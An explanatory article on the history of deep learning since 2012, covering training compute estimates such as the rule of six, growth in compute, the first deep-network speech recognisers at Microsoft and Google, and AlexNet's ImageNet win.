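# Deep learning since 2012: its first commercial products and the growth of computing power behind its progress

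## What do deep learning, compute and scaling mean?

Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, which learn their own features from data. A feature is any property of the input that helps with the task, such as an edge in a photograph or a vowel in a recording. In older systems, engineers designed most features by hand. Companies put deep learning into commercial products around 2012, first for speech recognition and then for image recognition. It now underlies chatbots, coding agents and image generators.

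Compute means the arithmetic that computers do to train or run such a network. Scaling means enlarging the network, its training data and its training compute while keeping the method roughly the same. The usual example is OpenAI's GPT series of language models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in one kind of training.

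### Neural networks and training

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it. In stages called layers, it turns one list of numbers (for example, the brightness of every pixel in an image) into another (a probability for every possible label). To compute each output number, a typical layer multiplies every input number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called a bias, and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative results with zero. Without the non-linear step, a stack of such layers could do no more than a single layer.

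The weights and biases are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 1,000 others has a million weights and 1,000 biases. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

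Training starts from random parameters, so the first predictions are useless. The training program runs a batch of examples through the network (the forward pass) and measures the error. It then works back from the last layer to the first (the backward pass) to calculate how a slight change in each parameter would raise or lower the error. It adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, then repeats the process with the next batch. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens with a full batch of 3.2 million, which works out to roughly 94,000 rounds of adjustment.

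The loss measures a model's error. For a language model, it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. Suppose a model gives the correct token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 at three successive places in a text. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average, the loss, is 1.39. If further training raises the last probability from 0.125 to 0.25, the loss falls to 1.16. The loss would be zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1.

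This loss is also called log-perplexity. Raising the number *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is 4 in the first case above. This means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. On the Penn Treebank, an old standard collection of English text, Brown and colleagues reported a perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3, against 35.8 for the best earlier model tested in the same way. The corresponding losses are 3.02 and 3.58, so a small drop in loss can mean a large drop in uncertainty.

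### Matrix multiplication and GPUs

The weights of a layer can be arranged in a grid, or matrix, with one row for each output and one column for each input. The inputs for many tokens, set side by side, form a second matrix. Multiplying the two gives the layer's outputs for all those tokens at once, and nearly all the arithmetic in a modern language model is matrix multiplication of this kind. In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) counted the operations needed to train one layer of BERT, a Google language model, and found that matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of them.

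Each entry in the resulting matrix depends only on one row of the first matrix and one column of the second, not on the other entries, so a chip can compute thousands of entries at the same time. This suits a graphics processor (GPU), which engineers first designed to repeat the same small calculation across the many pixels of a screen. Newer GPUs also contain special units for matrix multiplication.

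Running time also depends on moving data between memory and processor. In the BERT measurements, matrix multiplications took only 61% of the running time. Most of the rest went to steps that involve little calculation but move a lot of data, leaving much of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. According to *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024), arithmetic mostly limits the matrix multiplications in training, where many tokens are processed together, whereas memory mostly limits a trained model generating text one token at a time.

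### FLOP: speed and total work

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or addition of two decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, while a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The two are easily confused. Laws that set compute thresholds use the total. For example, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks".

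Speed and total are linked by a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × seconds of training × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's advertised speed that a real run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, puts it at around 30–50% for large training runs. The guide gives the example of ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model that took about 2,500 days of computing time on a V100, an Nvidia GPU with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second. At 30% utilisation, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

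Compute figures from different sources may use different counting rules or units. Some software counts a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, but chip makers usually count it as two, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* does the same. Older papers often give totals in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the total work done in a day by a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

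### The rule of six

Developers do not always publish their chip-hours. If they publish the size of the model and of its training data, there is a second way to estimate the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass has two matrix multiplications per layer, each as large as the one in the forward pass. One calculates how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, which is used in the calculation for the previous layer. The other calculates how the loss depends on the layer's weights, which is used to correct them. Each adds 2 FLOP per parameter, for 6 in all. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, writes this out for a single layer, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan,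 McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses the same count for whole language models. The correction itself adds little computation because it happens once per batch, not once per token.

For GPT-3, the calculation is 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues, using a slightly more exact parameter count, give 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI trained the model on V100s. At 30% utilisation, one V100 would have taken about 265 years, and 10,000 would have taken about ten days.

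The rule is an approximation. It ignores attention, the part of a language model that compares tokens with one another. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. For a model of GPT-3's shape reading 2,048 tokens at a time, Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula adds only about 1.4%, but the share rises with longer texts. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, the rule should count only those active parameters. Some developers save memory by running the forward pass twice. The chips then do the work of four forward passes instead of three, or about 8 FLOP per parameter per token, as *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) shows.

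These errors are much smaller than the uncertainty about models whose makers disclose little. Epoch AI expects the estimates in its best grade to be right within a factor of 3 and those in its worst grade within a factor of about 30. Its figure for GPT-4 is based on second-hand reports of the hardware and the training time.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

Language models use compute in three places. The first is pretraining, the initial stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of data. The GPT-3 calculation above covers only pretraining, which for several years accounted for nearly all of a model's training compute.

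Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by reward, which developers use after pretraining to improve a model's reasoning, coding and other skills. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes the better attempts more likely. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) breaks an RL budget down into these three steps. RL at first added little to the compute used for pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute for its pretraining. A year later, RL could take the larger share. The software company Cursor wrote in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it had used more compute to train its coding model after pretraining than to pretrain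 the base model. For recent models, a figure that covers only pretraining can therefore miss more than half of the training compute.

Inference is the use of the finished model. It needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 350 billion FLOP for each token that GPT-3 reads or writes. At that rate, processing 900 billion tokens would take as much compute as training GPT-3 did. The developer does a training run once but runs inference every time someone uses the model, and models that reason at length before they answer need many more tokens per question. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D in 2025.

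Research and development includes much more than the training runs that produce released models, so a model's training compute is much less than the total its developer used to create it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Their estimates for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, in slightly later periods, are 12% and 23%. The rest of the money paid for things like experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

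### Growth rates

Training compute has grown by multiplication and not by steady addition, and writers describe the same growth in several ways. If compute grows by a factor *g* each year, then

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log *g*

powers of ten per year = log₁₀ *g*

For growth of 5× a year, the first formula gives 12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.609, or 5.2 months, and the second gives 0.7. The table includes a doubling every two years, the pace usually associated with Moore's law for computer chips.

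| Growth per year | Doubling time | Powers of ten per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41× | 24 months | 0.15 |
| 2× | 12 months | 0.30 |
| 4× | 6 months | 0.60 |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1.00 |

Powers of ten make large growth factors easier to work with, because multiplying the factors means adding the exponents. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. That is 1,600 times GPT-3's total, or 3.2 powers of ten. At 5× a year, compute grows that much in a little over four and a half years. Small differences in the yearly factor compound into large ones. Over ten years, growth of 4× a year multiplies compute by about a million, and growth of 6× a year multiplies it by about 60 million.

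### Two claims about scaling

People who explain recent AI progress by scaling usually claim that the compute used to train leading models grew very fast, and that this growth caused much of the gain in what the models can do. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth at 5× a year for language models since 2020. It also makes a strong version of the second claim, calling the story of AI progress "dominated by scale".

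The first claim can be checked by counting FLOP, with the uncertainties described above, but the second is harder to establish. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) names three factors behind progress in machine learning: compute, data and better algorithms. The paper studies compute because compute is the easiest of the three to quantify, which does not make it the most important. Developers improved all three over the same years, so a chart of compute and ability rising together cannot show how much of the gain came from compute.

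## Which deep learning products were sold first?

Companies were selling neural networks well before 2012. In the 1990s, researchers at AT&T built a reader for bank cheques around LeNet-5, a network with several layers that learned its own features from images of characters. *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks* (Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio) reported that the system was in commercial use and read millions of cheques a month. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, 1998) put the figure at several million a day. The software located the amount on the cheque, cut the writing into possible characters and ran the network on each one. It then chose the best-scoring sequence that formed a valid amount. Banks considered such a reader worthwhile if it could read half of all cheques with less than 1% error, leaving the rest to human operators.

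LeNet-5 fits the definition of deep learning, so the first deep learning product came before 2012. That year, Microsoft and Google put networks with tens of millions of parameters into general speech recognition. These networks were larger than those in earlier products and replaced a method that had been standard for about 30 years. Most of the industry soon followed.

### How a speech recogniser worked

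Sak, Senior and colleagues (2015), in *Google voice search*, describe the traditional design. The software cuts the recording into frames of 10 milliseconds and turns each frame into a short list of numbers that describe its frequencies. An acoustic model then scores how well each frame fits each of the sounds of the language. A pronunciation dictionary links sequences of sounds to words, and a language model gives the probability of each sequence of words. The recogniser looks for the words that maximise

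p(audio | words) × p(words)

The acoustic model supplies the first factor and the language model supplies the second. If a recording fits "call Tom" twice as well as "call mom", but people say "call mom" ten times as often, the recogniser returns "call mom".

People speak at different speeds, so the software also has to work out which frames belong to which sound. Recognisers did this with a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a sequence of states, each standing for part of a sound, such as the start, middle or end of a vowel. At every frame, the model either stays in the same state or moves to another, each with a certain probability. It stays longer in each state when the speaker is slow. The states are "hidden" because the recording contains only the sound, so the software has to search for the sequence of states that fits it best.

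A vowel sounds different after an "m" than after a "k", so engineers gave each phoneme (a basic speech sound) separate states for different neighbouring sounds. They then merged similar states until a few thousand or fewer remained. Speech researchers call the merged states senones.

### What the deep network replaced

In the standard design, the acoustic model was a Gaussian mixture model, which described each state by a set of bell curves that together covered the frames the state usually produces. A frame near the centre of a curve got a high score. Microsoft's system for Switchboard, a standard test based on recorded telephone conversations, had 9,304 states with 40 curves each. Each curve needed a weight, plus a mean and a variance for each of 39 input numbers, for a total of 29.4 million parameters across the system.

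The deep network that replaced it took in 11 neighbouring frames at once, or 429 numbers. It passed them through seven hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 2,048 units each and gave a probability for each of the 9,304 states. It had 45.1 million parameters. The rest of the recogniser stayed the same, but one conversion was necessary. A network gives the probability of a state given the sound, whereas the hidden Markov model needs the probability of the sound given the state. Bayes' rule connects the two:

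p(sound | state) is proportional to p(state | sound) ÷ p(state)

Suppose that silence makes up 20% of all frames and one state of a rare vowel makes up 0.1%. If the network gives both a probability of 0.3 for some frame, dividing by these frequencies gives 1.5 for silence and 300 for the vowel state. The frame is much stronger evidence for the vowel state because that state is much rarer than silence.

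*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint paper from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, describes the network's advantages over mixture models. It argues that mixture models use their parameters inefficiently because each curve applies to only a small fraction of the data, while much more of the data bears on each weight in a network. Mixture models also work best when the input numbers are nearly independent. Because neighbouring frames are not, the models gained little from being given several at once, and engineers had to process the sound heavily beforehand. On TIMIT, a small standard speech collection, the best deep networks' share of wrong phonemes fell from 22.4% to 20.7% when the input was less heavily processed.

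Researchers first combined neural networks with hidden Markov models for speech recognition in the late 1980s, usually with a single hidden layer. *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) explains why mixture models became the standard instead. They took less computation to train, the work was easy to divide among many machines, and engineers learned to adapt them to individual speakers.

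### The research at Toronto and Microsoft

In 2009, Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton at Toronto trained networks with up to eight hidden layers on the TIMIT speech dataset. *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013) reports that the result was only slightly better than that of the best single system of the time. Google's Vincent Vanhoucke recounts in *Acoustic Modeling and Deep Learning* (2013) that Li Deng, a speech researcher at Microsoft, reviewed the work, did not believe it, and asked for detailed tables of the errors as proof. Microsoft then analyzed the errors and found that the network and the older system made very different mistakes, which was a reason to look further.

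Dahl joined Microsoft Research as an intern in June 2010. The team's test material was 24 hours of spoken queries from Bing's mobile voice search, such as "Denny's restaurant", with the background noise and sloppy pronunciation of real use. In *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2012), Dahl, Yu and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of about 2,000 units to predict 761 senones. It got 69.6% of the test queries entirely right, compared with 63.8% for the best mixture model.

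The improvement over the mixture model came more from predicting senones than from depth. On a separate set of queries used for tuning, a network with one hidden layer scored 59.3% when it predicted the states of plain phonemes and 68.1% when it predicted senones, compared with 65.5% for the best mixture model. Going from one hidden layer to five added another 2.2 points.

Training took about four days with a GPU. Dahl and colleagues estimated that it would have taken about three months without one.

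Dong Yu, one of the Microsoft authors, presented the work to colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia in October 2010. Frank Seide, a researcher there, joined the project to see whether the method would work with more data. Seide, Li and Yu (2011) tested it on Switchboard, with 309 hours of training speech, in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*. The word error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5%, a cut of about a third. This rate, the usual measure, is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. According to *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward* (Chang, 2011), training took about 20 days, and Seide, who had hoped for a gain of 16–20%, tested the latest version every few hours.

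Depth mattered much more here than on the Bing queries. In Hinton and colleagues' summary, a network with a single, very wide hidden layer had a word error rate of 25.7%, while the seven-layer network, with the same 45.1 million parameters, had a rate of 19.6%. Two further refinements lowered the seven-layer network's rate to 18.5%.

The comparison with 27.4% somewhat overstates the network's advantage, because that was the error rate of a mixture model that ran once over each recording and did not adapt to the speaker. A more elaborate mixture system, trained on 2,000 hours of speech and run several times over each recording, had already reached 18.6%. The network only matched this earlier best result on the test, but it used less than a sixth of the data and needed one pass. This made it very useful to companies that have to answer millions of users quickly.

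Slides from Microsoft (2013) describe more than ten years without improvement in speech recognition before deep networks. In *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Seide (2013) reported that deep networks had cut the error rate on Switchboard by over 40% and called this arguably the largest gain from any single technology in speech recognition. Seide's own group did the work, but the published error rates support the claim that the gain was unusually large.

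### The first products

Microsoft was the first to announce a product. In *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts*, a post published on 14 June 2012, Knies (2012) reported that the company was updating its Audio Video Indexing Service, which makes recordings searchable by the words spoken in them. Knies described this as the first release of speech recognition based on deep networks in a commercial product. In Microsoft's tests, the new system made 10–20% fewer errors than the best mixture models and took about 30% less processing time. Accuracy improved less than on Switchboard, perhaps because leading commercial systems already adapted to the speaker. To adapt, they processed each file several times, which the network made unnecessary.

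Google's work began in the summer of 2011 with another Toronto student, Navdeep Jaitly. Jaitly and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 2,560 units to predict 7,969 states, using 5,870 hours of speech from Google's voice search and Android dictation (the body of the paper gives 5,780). The network had a word error rate of 12.3%, compared with 16.0% for a mixture model trained on much more data. On YouTube videos, which are harder to transcribe, a second network trained on 1,400 hours of speech cut the rate from 52.3% to 47.6%.

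Training the voice search network took little computation by later standards. Its layer sizes imply about 41 million weights, and the 5,870 hours of audio contain about 2.1 billion frames. Each frame passes through every weight, so the rule of six applies with frames in place of tokens, and one pass through the data takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That pass took one GPU about 321 hours. Jaitly and colleagues describe six passes through a third of the data and four through all of it. The total is about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of GPT-3's. Even so, Vanhoucke estimated that the first experiment in 2011 would have taken a year on an ordinary processor.

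The network was also too slow at first for a live speech service. It uses nearly all its parameters for every frame, whereas a mixture model can skip most of its curves. Hinton and colleagues report that recognising one second of speech initially took 1.6 seconds. Storing the weights as 8-bit numbers and using fast processor instructions cut this to 0.21 seconds with no loss of accuracy.

Vanhoucke (2012) announced in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* on 6 August that Jelly Bean, the new version of Android, used a neural network to recognise speech, with over 20% fewer errors. In the slides from 2013, Vanhoucke called this the first "user-facing" system with deep networks. That is compatible with Microsoft's claim if "user-facing" means that the public speaks to the system directly, because Microsoft's service indexed existing recordings, while Google's answered people talking to their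 phones. Both launched before AlexNet won the 2012 image-recognition contest.

A later Google post, *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription* (Beaufays, 2015), dates the launch of LSTM networks in Android's recogniser to May 2012, but the papers do not support this. An LSTM is a different kind of network, with a memory that carries information from one frame to the next. Jaitly and colleagues' network had no such memory, and in June 2013 Vanhoucke described networks with one as still "on the verge" of a comeback. *Fast and Accurate Recurrent Neural Network Acoustic Models for Speech Recognition* (Google, 2015) describes the finding that LSTMs beat plain deep networks as recent. Google may have first switched on the plain network in May 2012, which would put it a few weeks ahead of Microsoft, but the post from August 2012 links the launch to Jelly Bean.

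Bing voice search, the source of the 2010 test data, later began using a deep network itself. Knies (2013) reports in *DNN Research Improves Bing Voice Search* that the word error rate on Windows Phone fell by 15% and that the service became twice as fast. In the same article, Yu said that most industrial speech recognisers by then used deep networks. Google's voicemail transcription switched later, keeping its mixture models until 2015, when LSTMs and a new language model roughly halved its errors.

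### Did the gain hold across laboratories?

One company's result could look strong because it was compared with a weak system or measured on a favorable test. The joint paper by Hinton and colleagues is the best check from the period because it collects results from several groups on different kinds of speech. The reductions in the last column are calculated from the error rates.

| Task | Group | Hours of training speech | Mixture model error | Deep network error | Reduction |
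|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, first test set | Microsoft | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Switchboard, second test set | Microsoft | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
| Google voice input | Google | 5,870 | 16.0% (more data) | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search (whole queries) | Microsoft | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube | Google | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| English broadcast news | IBM | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

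The network did better in every comparison, with training sets from 24 hours to nearly 6,000, so the gain was clearly not limited to Microsoft. But the size of the gain varied a lot. The two smallest reductions, on YouTube and broadcast news, were also the two where the mixture model adapted to individual speakers. Part of what the network learned was apparently how to cope with differences between voices, which the best older systems already handled in another way. Vanhoucke's slides also support this, with speaker adaptation improving small networks by up to 32% but a network with 60 million parameters by only 5%.

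The groups were not fully independent. Toronto contributed the method and the TIMIT experiments, while the three companies contributed the large-vocabulary tests. Dahl, Mohamed and Jaitly, all from Toronto, took the method with them when they interned at Microsoft, IBM and Google in 2010 and 2011. All the authors had a stake in its success. But each company compared the network with its own highly tuned system, and Google and Microsoft then put the method into products.

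Researchers later revised their explanation of the success. The Toronto method first trained the network one layer at a time, without labels, and then trained it in the usual way on labelled speech. This first step was called pretraining, though it differs from the next-token training of language models. Many researchers initially thought it was crucial, but it lowered the error rate on Switchboard by less than one percentage point. By 2013 Deng and colleagues considered it unnecessary when there was plenty of labelled data. They credited deeper networks, sensible starting weights, much faster hardware and the larger number of output states. Vanhoucke likewise called pretraining the "spark" of the revival but "essentially irrelevant" in hindsight, and gave more credit to GPUs and data. Computing power was therefore already one cause of the success in 2012, along with a better choice of what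 the network should predict.

### Why speech came first

Speech companies already had training data. Google's thousands of hours of recordings came from people using its products, and more arrived every day. The older recogniser, not people, transcribed most of them, and the researchers trained its replacement on the transcripts with high confidence scores.

They also had an existing product in which the network could replace the mixture model. Both did the same job, so the dictionary, the language model and most of the search software could stay as they were. A company starting a new kind of product would have had to build everything else as well. Google needed only about a year to get from Jaitly's internship to Jelly Bean.

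Finally, users noticed the errors. Yu told Chang that people would keep talking to their phones only if the software worked well from the start, before it could learn their voices. Bing queries averaged about two words, so a single mistake usually ruined the search and the user had to repeat it. In the 2010 test, the deep network reduced failed queries from 36 to 30 in every hundred.

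## What did the 2012 image-recognition contest change?

In autumn 2012, a deep network won the leading image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Deep networks had first improved speech products a few months earlier, so their success with images suggested that the method might be general. Within about two years, most computer vision researchers had switched to neural networks, and large companies were competing for the few people who knew how to train them.

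### The ImageNet contest

In 2006, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began planning a collection of pictures for every noun in English. Li's team took its categories from WordNet, a database of words and their relations, gathered images from the internet, and paid online workers to label them, according to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025). The collection, ImageNet, was complete in 2009 and grew to over 15 million images in about 22,000 categories, when most labelled collections held tens of thousands.

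A yearly contest began in 2010 with a subset of 1,000 categories. Entrants received about 1.2 million labelled images for training and 50,000 for checking their progress, and the organisers scored the programs on 150,000 others. The main measure was the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among the program's five best guesses. This allows for pictures with several objects. If a photograph shows a dog beside a bowl of cherries and the official label is "cherry", a program that puts "dog" first and "cherry" second still counts as correct. The stricter top-1 error considers only the first guess.

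The 2010 winner had a top-5 error of 28.2%. By 2012, the best published result on the same test images was 25.7%. Engineers decided how to describe small patches of a picture in numbers, and these systems learned from the training images only which descriptions went with which label.

### How AlexNet worked

Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two of Geoffrey Hinton's students at Toronto, built the winning network. Sutskever expected neural networks to keep improving with more data and saw ImageNet as the chance to show it. Krizhevsky had already written fast GPU software for networks that recognise small images. The team called its entry SuperVision, and the name AlexNet came later.

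AlexNet has eight layers with weights. The first five are convolutional, which means they need fewer weights because they reuse the same ones across the image. The input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. An ordinary layer, which connects every input to every output, would need over 600 million weights to produce 4,096 outputs from this image. AlexNet's first layer has only 96 small filters, each covering a patch of 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, for 363 weights per filter. The program moves each filter across the image four pixels at a time and records how strongly each patch matches it. An edge looks the same anywhere in a picture, so one filter can find it wherever it appears. After training, the first-layer filters mostly matched blobs of colour and edges at various angles.

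Later convolutional layers apply filters to the results of earlier ones, so they can respond to combinations of edges and textures. Pooling steps between some of the layers keep only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. The last three layers are fully connected, so each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, and the final layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 labels. The figures in the table are calculated from the layer sizes in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published in 2012. They count a multiplication and the addition after it as one step.

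| Layer | Contents | Weights | Steps per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 filters | 0.03 million | 105 million |
| 2 | 256 filters | 0.3 million | 224 million |
| 3 | 384 filters | 0.9 million | 150 million |
| 4 | 384 filters | 0.7 million | 112 million |
| 5 | 256 filters | 0.4 million | 75 million |
| 6 | 4,096 units | 37.7 million | 38 million |
| 7 | 4,096 units | 16.8 million | 17 million |
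| 8 | 1,000 units | 4.1 million | 4 million |

The convolutional layers hold less than 4% of AlexNet's roughly 60 million parameters but do over 90% of the arithmetic, because each of their weights is used at many places in the image. The rule of six would therefore underestimate the training compute by a factor of about twelve. A direct count over about 90 passes through the training images gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is roughly a sixth of the total estimated above for Google's first voice search network, so training AlexNet did not take an unusually large amount of computation for its time.

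### How the team trained it

Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics cards made for video games. According to Hsu, the cards were in a computer in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house, where he spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network.

Training speed was one difficulty. Most networks of the time passed each unit's total through a function such as tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. Where the curve is flat, changing a unit's weights hardly changes its output, so training slows. AlexNet instead used the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative totals with zero and does not level off for positive ones. In a test on a smaller network and smaller images, the version with rectified linear units reached a training error of 25% six times faster than the one with tanh. Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked the rectified linear unit first among the network's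 unusual features and wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without it.

Each card also had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so Krizhevsky put half of the filters on each and let the two cards exchange results only at certain layers.

The network was also large enough to overfit, meaning it could memorise its training images and do badly on new ones. Each label, one of 1,000 options, gives about 10 bits of information, so the 1.2 million labels gave about 12 million bits with which to set 60 million parameters. The team enlarged the training data by cutting 224 × 224 patches out of 256 × 256 images at random positions and mirroring some of them, which gives 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of each image. These versions are very similar, so they add much less information than 2,048 new photographs would, but without them the team would have had to use a much smaller network.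 The team also varied the colours slightly, because a change in lighting doesn't change what an object is.

The remaining defence was dropout, which Hinton's group had recently introduced. For each training image, the program switched off each unit in the first two fully connected layers with a probability of one half. Because a unit could not rely on particular other units being present, it had to learn something useful in many combinations. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed.

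### The result and the tests

The 15.3% figure is an average over seven networks. A 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, with a new prologue and epilogue, gives the steps that led to it.

| Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Runner-up (several classifiers averaged) | 26.2% |
| One AlexNet | 18.2% |
| One network with an extra layer, first trained on all of ImageNet | 16.6% |
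| Average of five AlexNets | 16.4% |
| Average of the five and two first trained on all of ImageNet | 15.3% |

A single network trained only on the contest's images was eight points better than the runner-up. Averaging the predictions of several networks and using extra training data widened the lead by about three more points.

The team also changed parts of the design to see how much each one mattered. Removing any of the middle layers raised the top-1 error by about two percentage points, and the team concluded that depth was important. These layers hold few of the network's weights, so having fewer parameters does not fully explain the increase. But they do much of the arithmetic, so the test does not separate the effect of depth from the effect of computation.

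Other changes had similar or smaller effects. Using two graphics cards instead of one, with twice as many filters in most convolutional layers, lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 points. Making neighbouring filters compete also lowered it by 1.2 points, and letting the pooling areas overlap lowered it by 0.3. None of these changes comes close to explaining a lead of eight points. Rectified linear units, dropout and the enlarged data probably mattered more, since they made it possible to train a network of this size, but the paper gives no contest score without them.

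### How much was new?

The basic design was more than 20 years old. Researchers trained networks with several layers in the 1980s, and Yann LeCun and colleagues published a convolutional network for handwritten digits in 1990. Its successors read bank cheques. Rectified linear units were newer, dating from 2010.

Convolutional networks had won contests with the help of GPUs before AlexNet. In 2011, DanNet, which Dan Cireşan and others built in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, won four image-recognition contests on smaller collections of images. Krizhevsky and colleagues noted that their two-GPU arrangement resembled one of Cireşan's designs. Schmidhuber has long complained of getting too little credit. The journalist Cade Metz partly agreed in an interview for Gradient Dissent's *Cade Metz — The Stories Behind the Rise of AI*, saying that others became better known largely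 because giant companies backed them.

AlexNet was the first system to combine deep networks, large datasets and GPUs to recognise everyday objects in photographs. Hsu describes this as the first time the three were combined, but Jaitly had combined them for Google's speech recogniser the year before. AlexNet's contribution was to take on a much harder image task than DanNet's, with a network large enough for it.

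The contest gives some evidence that more data did little for older methods but that AlexNet's neural network needed it. Entrants in 2010 and 2011 also had over a million labelled images, yet the best systems improved only slightly. The runner-up in 2012 had the same images as AlexNet and finished far behind. Even with 1.2 million images, AlexNet overfitted badly until the team enlarged the set. The 2017 epilogue calls Li's dataset the "essential missing ingredient".

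Hardware determined how large the network could be and how often the team could retrain it. If training without GPUs had slowed AlexNet down by as much as Dahl and colleagues estimated for their speech network, each run would have taken about four months, and Krizhevsky could have completed only three in the year. The team wrote in their 2012 paper that faster GPUs and bigger datasets would be enough to improve the results further. They based this early case for scaling on a few comparisons within one project, and had not measured how error changed as data or compute grew over a wide range.

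### The contests after 2012

Vision researchers had been hostile to neural networks. The 2017 prologue recalls that, at about the time of AlexNet, the leading conference in the field rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. When Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in Florence in October 2012, many experienced researchers were still unconvinced, though LeCun, who was there, called it a turning point. The next contests settled the matter. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives these winning results:

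| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The networks became much deeper. VGG, from Oxford, came second in 2014 with an error of 7.3% and up to 19 layers. *Fathom* (2016) attributes its success to the finding that many layers of small filters are easier to train than fewer layers of large ones. Three layers of 3 × 3 filters cover the same 7 × 7 pixel area as one layer of 7 × 7 filters, but use 27 weights per pair of input and output channels instead of 49. They also apply the non-linear step three times instead of once. GoogLeNet, Google's winner that year, had 22 layers. It dropped large fully connected layers, which held most of AlexNet's parameters, and averaged the last filter responses instead, as *Transfer Learning for Action Unit Recognition* (2018) describes.

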